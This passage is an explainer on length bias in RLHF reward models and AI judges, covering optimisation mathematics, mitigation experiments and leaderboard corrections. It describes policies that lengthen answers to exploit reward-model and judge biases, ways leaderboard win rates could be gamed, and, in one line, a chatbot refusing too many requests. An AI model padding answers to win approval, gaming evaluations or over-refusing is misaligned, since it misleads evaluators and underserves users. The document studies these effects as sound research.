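Singhal and colleagues also drew stronger conclusions in 2024 than in 2023. In 2023 they wrote that their results did not necessarily invalidate the potential of RLHF, that more extensive preference data than the open datasets, like the data behind Meta's Llama 2, might avoid the problem, and that the findings might not apply to larger closed models. In 2024 they wrote that the results "call into question improvements in PPO" and the ability of reward models to learn from preferences.

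The revision adds evidence from a somewhat larger reward model and from policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or PPO. With DPO, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD, so PPO was not the only method that lengthened answers. The researchers also ran PPO against their harmlessness reward model, which slightly favoured short answers, and this policy's answers did not get longer.

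None of the additions tests a large policy or a commercial laboratory's preference data. The experiments support a narrower claim that, with a 7-billion-parameter model and the open data of 2023, training toward a length target improved AI judges' ratings about as much as training on a learned reward. The first version's cautious wording fits that evidence better.

### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias

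The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the policy trained on their labels more than doubled the length of its answers. The mathematics of RLHF helps to explain this. For a fixed reward model r and KL coefficient β, one policy achieves the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The ideal policy multiplies the supervised model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. PPO only approximates this policy, and short training runs may stop well before reaching it.

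*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the formula to a bias that a reward model learned from its labels. If the bias raises one answer's score by d points relative to another's, it multiplies the policy's odds of writing that answer by exp(d / β). The WebGPT raters' slight preference for length corresponds to a gap of about 0.23 points. With β at 0.04, the ideal policy would write the longer answer exp(0.23 / 0.04), or roughly 300, times as often as the shorter one if the supervised model were equally likely to write either.

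A second calculation shows which features of an answer change most. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work through a case in which the features of the supervised model's answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential factor gives another bell curve of the same width with its centre in a new place. If the features are uncorrelated, the average of each one moves by:

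shift = variance × reward weight / β

Suppose quality has a variance of 0.25 and a reward weight of 1, while length has a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. If β is 1, quality moves by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and length moves by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, more than three times as far, even though its weight is a fifth as large.

The two shifts are in different units, so we also compare their effects on the reward. The change in quality adds 0.25 and the change in length adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so length accounts for 39% of the gain. If the variance of quality were 0.05, quality would add only 0.05, and length would account for about three quarters of the gain with the same reward weights.

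Variance matters because training can only favour answers that the policy sometimes writes. A small model's answers to a question may range from 50 to 200 tokens, but if the model doesn't know the answer, perhaps none will be correct. Training can then easily make the model write more, but rewarding correctness has little effect.

Length and quality are usually correlated, so rewarding one also shifts the other. If their covariance in the example is 0.5 (a correlation of 0.5), the shift in length becomes (4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) / 1 = 1.3, and the shift in quality becomes 0.35. Even if the reward model had no length bias and gave length no weight, the policy's answers would still move by 0.5 on the length scale, because better answers tend to be longer.

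*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that under light optimisation, any measurable behaviour changes by approximately its covariance with the reward, divided by β, whether or not the distributions are bell curves. This is the covariance across the answers that the supervised model might give to the same prompt.

They also derive an exact rule for best-of-N sampling. If U is the share of the supervised model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the average change in a behaviour is N times the covariance between that behaviour and U^(N − 1). As N grows, U^(N − 1) gets close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so whatever is common among those answers becomes common in the output.

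Singhal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward on WebGPT. If length and reward both followed bell curves, the best-scoring of eight samples would on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean in reward and about one standard deviation (0.72 × 1.42) above the mean in length. Selecting the best of eight would produce this increase in length without any reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, and that the bias must come from the learned reward.

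### Limiting length during training

The same formula suggests that a stronger KL penalty limits improvements in quality as well as growth in length, because tripling β divides every shift by three. Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12 and also tried three other changes to PPO. Reward scaling adjusts each score by the running average and spread of recent scores, which steadies training. A length penalty lowers the reward as answers grow. The last method excludes from training any answer more than 24 tokens longer than the supervised model's average.

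The table shows the average length of each policy's answers in tokens, and how often the judges preferred those answers to ordinary PPO's. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
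| Ignoring long answers | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |

In every run that worked, answers were still longer than the supervised model's, and the reward model scored them lower than ordinary PPO's. The judges also preferred ordinary PPO in every case, though sometimes by very little. On WebGPT, reward scaling shortened the average answer by 102 tokens and lowered the average reward score by 0.3 points, yet it still won 49% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO had apparently lengthened its answers well past the point where extra length helped, even with AI judges.

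The stronger KL penalty had roughly the effect the formula suggests. On RLCD, the reward gain at constant length fell from 0.25 to 0.12, and the non-length share of the total gain fell from 27% to 19%. The share on Stack barely changed, at 57%. On WebGPT it rose to 15%, but only because the total gain had shrunk, and the gain at constant length was still just 0.03. These shares are approximate, since two tables in the first version imply different total gains for this WebGPT run, 0.20 and 0.39.

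Changing the preference data worked better in one case. The policy trained on the length-balanced Stack labels wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the supervised model's. The judges preferred its answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that RLHF can improve answers without lengthening them.

The results on the other datasets were less encouraging. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced labels won only 44% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO, and balancing made the WebGPT reward model too inaccurate to be worth using. Adding random pairs to the WebGPT data produced a policy whose answers averaged 139 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues nonetheless identify reward models as the main source of the bias. In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues also tested training settings and tricks at large scale first, then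 turned to the reward model for further improvement.

By 2026 reward models were much better, but models trained against them still wrote longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge, its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 while its average answer doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The smaller Qwen3-4B's answers on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

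They then repeated the training with a method that controls length. Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, almost the same length as before training. The higher score therefore did not depend on the doubling in length. In 2023 a length target could match the learned reward, but here the learned reward improved the model more when its answers stayed the same length.

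Li and colleagues also explain why simpler penalties tend to fail. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. A conventional penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each extra token. If all the answers in a group are about equally good, length almost entirely determines which ones are rewarded, and the policy learns to write short answers regardless of their quality. In their mathematics experiments, every strength of penalty they tried quickly shortened the answers and damaged performance. This may also be why the length penalty failed on two of the three datasets in 2023, although the training algorithm was different.

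Their alternative multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

R′ = R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α at 0.33, the value they chose, a reward of 0.9 is reduced to 0.68 for an answer of average length and to 0.54 for one twice as long. For two answers with a reward of 0.1, the same difference in length changes the result by only 0.015. The policy therefore gains much more by shortening a good answer than by shortening a bad one. To choose α, they looked for the strongest setting at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost never fall below its group's average.

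Shorter answers can have drawbacks that a chat benchmark misses. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the same Skywork reward model, but used a conventional length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open trivia fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

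Accuracy and confidence did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, which takes up tokens, so the model sounded surer of answers that were more often wrong. Li and colleagues evaluated their chat models mainly on benchmark scores and length, so it is unclear whether their multiplicative method avoids this problem.

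## Why AI judges and human raters favoured longer answers

Singhal and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether their policies had improved. An AI judge is usually an ordinary chat model instructed to compare answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularise the method. Its prompt gives the model a user's question and two answers, and asks it to pick the better one or declare a tie. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

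AI judges were cheap and seemed accurate. In *AlpacaFarm*, a thousand comparisons cost $12 with simulated raters and $300 with crowdworkers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But a judge that shares the raters' mistakes will agree with them more often, so researchers can't detect a shared bias by measuring agreement.

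A bias shared by the reward model and the AI judge can also hide a fault in the reward model. Suppose a policy learns to restate its main point at the end of every answer. The reward model scores the longer answers higher, so training appears to be working. Careful readers would gain nothing from the repetition and should prefer the new answers no more than half the time. But an AI judge with the same bias towards length might prefer them 60% of the time, and the researchers would record an improvement.

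The two biases probably overlapped. Many of the models used as judges had themselves been trained with RLHF, which Zheng and colleagues give as a reason why the models' verdicts match people's. The panel that approved of the length-only policies came from AlpacaFarm, whose designers had tuned the panel to reproduce raters' stylistic preferences as well as their judgments of quality. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a later study, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

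### Tests of AI judges in 2023

In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested judges with padding that could not have improved an answer. They took 23 model answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original list, so five items became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

| Judge | Failure rate |
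|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 91.3% (21 of 23) |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% (21 of 23) |
| GPT-4 | 8.7% (2 of 23) |

The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they were not choosing at random. GPT-4 favoured the padded answers far less often than the other two judges did, although with only 23 answers its true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%. Repeated list items are also fairly easy to notice, so a judge that rejects them could still favour padding that is harder to spot.

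Saito, Wataoka and colleagues studied more ordinary differences in length that October, in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023). They generated 100 answers to each of three writing tasks, one of them a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference was large. But a longer blog post may well be better, so the researchers then compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's, using Anthropic's preference data.

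Their measure of bias is the judge's error rate on pairs where people chose the shorter answer minus its error rate on pairs where people chose the longer one. Any disagreement with the human label counts as an error. The table below works through an invented example with 100 pairs.

| | Judge chose the longer | Judge chose the shorter | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the longer (60 pairs) | 48 | 12 | 20% |
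| People chose the shorter (40 pairs) | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The bias is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. This judge chose the longer answer 68 times, compared with 60 for people. The score is positive when the judge's mistakes lean towards longer answers and negative when they lean towards shorter ones. On the real data, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Saito and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did in this setting, and that it improved on GPT-3.5 by less than the repetitive-list test suggested.

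However, the measure probably overstates the difference between GPT-4 and people. If the judge in the example had wrongly chosen the longer answer only 12 times in the second row, it would have chosen the longer answer 60 times in all, as often as people did. But its error rates would be 20% and 30%, so it would still score 0.10. When people usually prefer the longer answer, a judge that merely disagrees with them at random some of the time will get a positive score.

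Saito and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned to choose longer answers as a shortcut for imitating people, since the raters in this dataset also tended to prefer them. They say the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have had the same tendency, but they did not test this. They also cite summarisation research in which GPT-4 preferred shorter texts on some criteria, so the bias may depend on the task.

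A third piece of evidence comes from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which compared language models trained on different collections of example answers. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Among the models with 13 billion parameters, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens per answer. Answers with many different tokens are usually long, although repeating a word adds length without adding a new token.

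The correlation doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged answers by length alone, and the researchers say they don't believe it did. The model with the highest win rate, 70.5%, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT that people had shared, which were probably good examples as well as long ones. But the win rates clearly missed some abilities that mattered. A model trained on Flan V2, a collection of conventional language tasks, had a win rate of only 3.2%, despite having the highest score of the group on a standard test of factual knowledge.

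### What human raters preferred

AlpacaFarm measured the preferences of human and simulated raters in the same setting. The 16 human raters were crowdworkers chosen because they agreed with the researchers on a qualifying test.

| | Human raters | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the longer answer | 62% | 64% |
| Preferred the answer with a list | 69% | 63% |

Part of this may be a sensible preference for fuller answers, but the working conditions make some bias plausible. Crowdworkers were told to consider whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and a comparison was expected to usually take no more than a minute. That left little time to check facts, but they could see at a glance that an answer was long or contained a list. WebGPT's raters spent far longer on each comparison and favoured longer answers less strongly, but they were comparing different kinds of answers.

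One result suggests that length influenced the crowdworkers. The researchers asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the answers averaged 333. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters and trained with PPO on human feedback, wrote answers about twice as long. The crowdworkers compared each model's answers with Davinci-003's, and preferred the small model's 55.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 52.9% of the time. The researchers were surprised that such a small model could match ChatGPT and thought the limit on ChatGPT's answers was the likely reason.

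The simulated raters instead favoured the shortened ChatGPT answers, giving them a win rate of 61.4%, compared with 46.8% for a similar small model trained on simulated feedback. In this comparison, people may have been more easily swayed by length than the AI judges, despite the almost identical overall figures of 62% and 64%.

AlpacaFarm's figures also help to interpret Saito and colleagues' measure of bias. The simulated panel chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for human raters, and agreed with the human majority 65% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the panel disagreed with people on roughly 49% of pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 27% of pairs where they chose the longer one. Its bias score would therefore be about 0.22, even though it chose longer answers hardly more often than people did. GPT-4's score of 0.328 is higher, so it probably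 did have some extra preference for length, but much of the score could come from ordinary disagreement.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* had 18 researchers and students assess answers more carefully. They could use a search engine, and marked an answer acceptable only if it did what the user asked, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. GPT-4 gave a higher win rate to a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT-written answers (48.6%) than to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written ones (43.4%). The human assessors, however, found more of the larger model's answers acceptable.

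This reversal is suggestive, but the two evaluations measured different things. A model can write acceptable answers more often than its rival and still lose most direct comparisons if its answers are plain. The researchers did not measure how the assessors' preferences varied with length, so the 0.96 correlation is evidence only about GPT-4.

### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers later tried to remove the effect of length from the results after judging. They started with AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm. By 2024, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The designers had originally not corrected for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. This became a problem once developers were competing for places on the leaderboard, because they could raise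 a model's score just by making its answers longer.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic( model term + length term + instruction term )

The logistic function is the one that turns a gap in score into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term represents how much better or worse the model is than the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder than others for the baseline. The length term is:

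φ × tanh( (model's length − baseline's length) / standard deviation of the difference )

The number φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on a particular model. The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so each additional stretch of text has less effect than the one before.

The second step sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each instruction, and averages the results to get the length-controlled win rate. Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a φ of 0.8 and no instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.21), or 55%. If the two answers were the same length, the length term would be zero and the chance would be logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

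The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The table shows some of the results from March 2024, with average answer length in characters.

| Model | Length | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | up 9 |
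| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral model | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

Snorkel's small open model went from six points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to ten points behind. Commercial models generally gained, while the biggest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. The same pattern would appear if their developers had used reward models that favoured length, without thinking about AlpacaEval.

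To see how easily prompting could change the scores, the researchers told models to be concise or to answer in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. With length control, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that length instructions could move another model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. These instructions change an answer's content as well as its length, so a fair measure could still score the answers differently.

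The correction let developers inflate a model's win rate in a new way, by cutting its answers to a few characters except where they were unusually good and about as long as the baseline's. The formula would then attribute all the bad answers to their short length and predict an excellent win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the formula would attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This reduced the false win rate to 12.2% without noticeably affecting ordinary models.

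Length control also brought the leaderboard closer to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking did not correct for length at the time. If the AI judge had valued length only as much as the voters did, correcting for length would probably have made the match worse. The improvement suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people did, at least for models whose developers had learned to exploit this.

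### Style control in Chatbot Arena

People's votes also showed a length effect. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high in the Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed that GPT-4o mini used many lists and line breaks and that Claude refused somewhat too many requests.

LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena, measured the first of these that August in *Does style matter?* (2024). The Arena already used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate each chatbot's strength from the votes. LMSYS added terms for style:

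P(A beats B) = logistic( strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference )

The calculation estimates the strengths and the style coefficient γ together. If people often vote for the longer answer regardless of which chatbot wrote it, γ accounts for that tendency, so a long-winded chatbot no longer gets credit for length. For length, the style difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), adjusted to a common scale. Before that adjustment, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS calculated similar differences for headers, bold text and lists.

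The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong chatbots, an answer one unit longer on the adjusted scale would win about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists seems to have come from the length of the answers that contained them.

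The table shows how some chatbots' overall ranks changed. Chatbots could share a rank when the votes did not clearly separate them.

| Chatbot | Original | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

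Controlling for formatting lowered GPT-4o mini's standing more than controlling for length did, and Claude 3 Opus gained mostly from the formatting control. Length had more influence across all the votes, but an individual chatbot's rank could depend more on its formatting. On a set of harder prompts, controlling for both moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th.

These are the best data on what ordinary users preferred, because the voters asked their own questions and did not know which chatbot had written which answer. They still can't prove that length caused the votes. LMSYS points out that chatbots that write out their reasoning may give longer answers that are also more often correct, in which case controlling for length discounts some real quality. The group proposed randomised trials to settle the matter. It later controlled for emoji and emotional tone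 as well, as described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

### AI judges in 2026

Whether AI judges still favour longer answers in 2026 depends on the test. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 articles. When the models writing the summaries could choose the length, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge reached a decision. The winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Longer summaries may have covered more of the article, so the 74% may partly reflect a reasonable preference for coverage.

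Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias. They tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was never above 0.011. They contrast this with the large effects reported in 2023, but their test used only one benchmark and one set of judging instructions.

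Neither test held the content of the answers constant. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did, using 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, a language model had expanded the shorter answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five judges date from 2024 and 2025 and were also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so the two studies' results can be compared.

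| Judge | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Three judges favoured the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 may be noise, but the difference between Claude and Llama is too large for noise to explain.

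The two columns are compatible if judges choose clearly better answers for their content and length matters only when the content is the same. Even so, the correlations in the second column are surprisingly small. In most preference data, people tend to prefer longer answers, and these judges agreed with MT-Bench's human experts more than 80% of the time when the experts had a preference. If those experts also tended to prefer longer answers, a judge with no bias of its own should still have shown some correlation with length.

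Soumik also checked whether the judges could recognise when length was useful. In 25 further pairs, he cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges that favoured padding could tell when an answer was missing something, but they also gave credit for text that added nothing. He tried several ways of prompting the judges and combining their verdicts, but none reduced the preference for padding in every judge.

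Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown answers to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

Reward models vary in a similar way. Fein and colleagues found that several recent ones penalise long answers. If a developer trains a policy against one of those and evaluates it with Llama 3.3, the judge may mark the policy down for being concise, while Claude Sonnet 4 could rate the same policy as an improvement.

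## When a longer answer was better and when it only looked better

An evaluator can be right to favour a longer answer. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and one answer gives only a time while a longer one adds that a soft yolk needs less. An evaluator who prefers the longer answer has found it more useful. The preference is a mistake only if the extra words add nothing, as when they repeat the time, or if they hide a fault, such as a wrong time in an explanation that looks thorough.

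Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to optimise, since longer answers may be more informative, but they were troubled that PPO did little to raise the reward in any other way. A preference label is the same whether the longer answer was better or the rater only mistook it for better. Lamparth and colleagues argue that more labels wouldn't help, because many different reward functions fit the same comparisons and length usually carries some information about quality.

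Researchers therefore need other evidence. They can change an answer's length while keeping its content the same, as in the repetitive-list test of AI judges, or make the longer answer the worse one. They can also check answers against a standard that doesn't depend on approval, such as a list of facts the answer should contain.

Ordinary comparisons can be almost useless for telling whether raters prefer an answer for its quality or its length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. Raters chose it 66.9% of the time, but either property could have been the reason. The researchers then brought back 12 raters for 300 more judgments in which the weaker answer was longer. They acknowledge that rewriting an answer to a new length may also change its quality, which is a problem for most experiments of this kind.

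### Longer answers that said more

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make the fullest case for the benign reading. They split an answer's quality, as a judge sees it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure as conditional entropy, or roughly how much varied content the answer contains given the prompt. It usually grows with length. On this account, judges favour longer answers for the extra information they carry rather than for their length itself.

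To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in various flawed ways while keeping the information mass about the same. Another copy of GPT-4 compared each answer with an ordinary one. Answers repeated three times were three times as long but added no information, and they won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, as did biased, illogical and self-contradictory ones. When the researchers asked for detailed or concise answers instead, the detailed ones beat the ordinary ones and the concise ones lost.

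The human raters agreed with this ranking. Hu and colleagues had recruited 25 of them from the technology industry, all of whom knew language models well. The study also repeated the comparisons against answers of similar length, grouped into 200-word bands. The table gives win rates against ordinary GPT-4 answers, except in the last column, which gives win rates against answers in the same length band.

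| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled win rate for differing so much from people's actual preferences. The criticism seems a little unfair, since length control is meant to estimate which model would win if the answers were equally long. The differences are much smaller in the last column, which is the better comparison.

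That column also suggests that people were responding to more than length. The detailed answers' win rate fell from 11.6 points above 50% to 6 points above when the lengths were similar, so about half of their lead remained. The concise answers still lost clearly, but because the length bands were so wide, they may still have been somewhat shorter than the answers they were compared with.

Making answers longer eventually stopped helping. The researchers asked GPT-4 for answers in each length band and had the AI judge compare them with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

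| Average length in words | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

Information mass kept rising up to the longest band, but the win rate eventually dropped. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. People may stop favoring longer answers sooner than AI judges do. When one prompt asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

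The same approach gives a rough estimate of how much training improved answers apart from their length. Hu and colleagues compared the open TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO training, which had lengthened their answers by about 40%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points against the ordinary answers and by 3.2 points against answers of similar length. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the answers compared were of similar length, at least as measured by an AI judge.

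This makes the benign reading plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether the raters were right. Information mass doesn't measure truth, so an invented date adds to it as much as a real one. Desirability is supposed to cover correctness, but Hu and colleagues define it as the probability that the judge will accept the answer, so a false statement lowers it only if the judge notices the error. The experiments show that judges like informative answers and dislike obvious padding, but they could still be fooled by errors they don't notice.

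For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two researchers labeled the parts of 500 answers from ten language models to see what the extra words contained. About 18% of the material was irrelevant and another 5% was conversational filler. Most of the rest either answered the question or added related information, and the newer models added more related information than the older ones.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) checked whether answers contained the items a user would need to make a decision. Models left out some of these items when they were told that the user preferred short answers.

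| Model | Median length in words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162 → 108 | 97% → 94% | 47% → 40% |

This is better evidence for the benign reading than any win rate, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preference. A rater who marked down Gemini's 84-word answers would often have had good reason to. But the models cut optional material more heavily than critical material, and GPT-6 Luna shortened its answers by a third while losing very little that mattered.

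Longer answers can also be harder to use. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed the least understanding, and were most often confused again, after the longest quarter of an AI tutor's replies. The tutor may have written more when a student was already struggling, so length may not have caused the confusion.

### Prompts that call for longer answers

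A reward model that ignores length will also make mistakes if people want more detail for some questions than for others. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the earlier fixes. They contrast a request to explain something "like I'm five", which they say usually calls for a longer answer, with a specific question about what makes garlic spicy.

They trained reward models on the WebGPT data with and without two of those repairs, length balancing and ODIN's separate heads for quality and length. They also built an adaptive version of the second method, which keeps the length score and decides from the prompt how much weight to give it:

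reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

When a prompt's weight on length is near zero, the reward depends almost entirely on quality, but a large positive weight gives longer answers extra credit. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer the raters preferred.

| Reward model | Overall agreement | Failures when raters chose the longer answer | Failures when raters chose the shorter answer |
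|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive", and the two repairs more than doubled the failure rate on them. They identified these pairs by whether the raters chose the longer answer, not by reading the prompts. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would never fail on such pairs, and any method that reduces the preference for length is likely to raise the failure rate. The increase is therefore not strong evidence that the repairs removed something people legitimately wanted.

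The fall in overall agreement is also ambiguous. If raters sometimes chose a longer answer by mistake, a reward model that corrected the mistake would agree with them less often.

The adaptive model is more informative, because its weight for length depends only on the prompt. If it predicts raters' choices better than the ordinary model, their preference for length must vary with the question in a way a model can learn. On WebGPT it was one percentage point more accurate. Bu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets and with two other base models, and the adaptive model was more accurate in only one of those four tests. But it consistently beat the two repairs.

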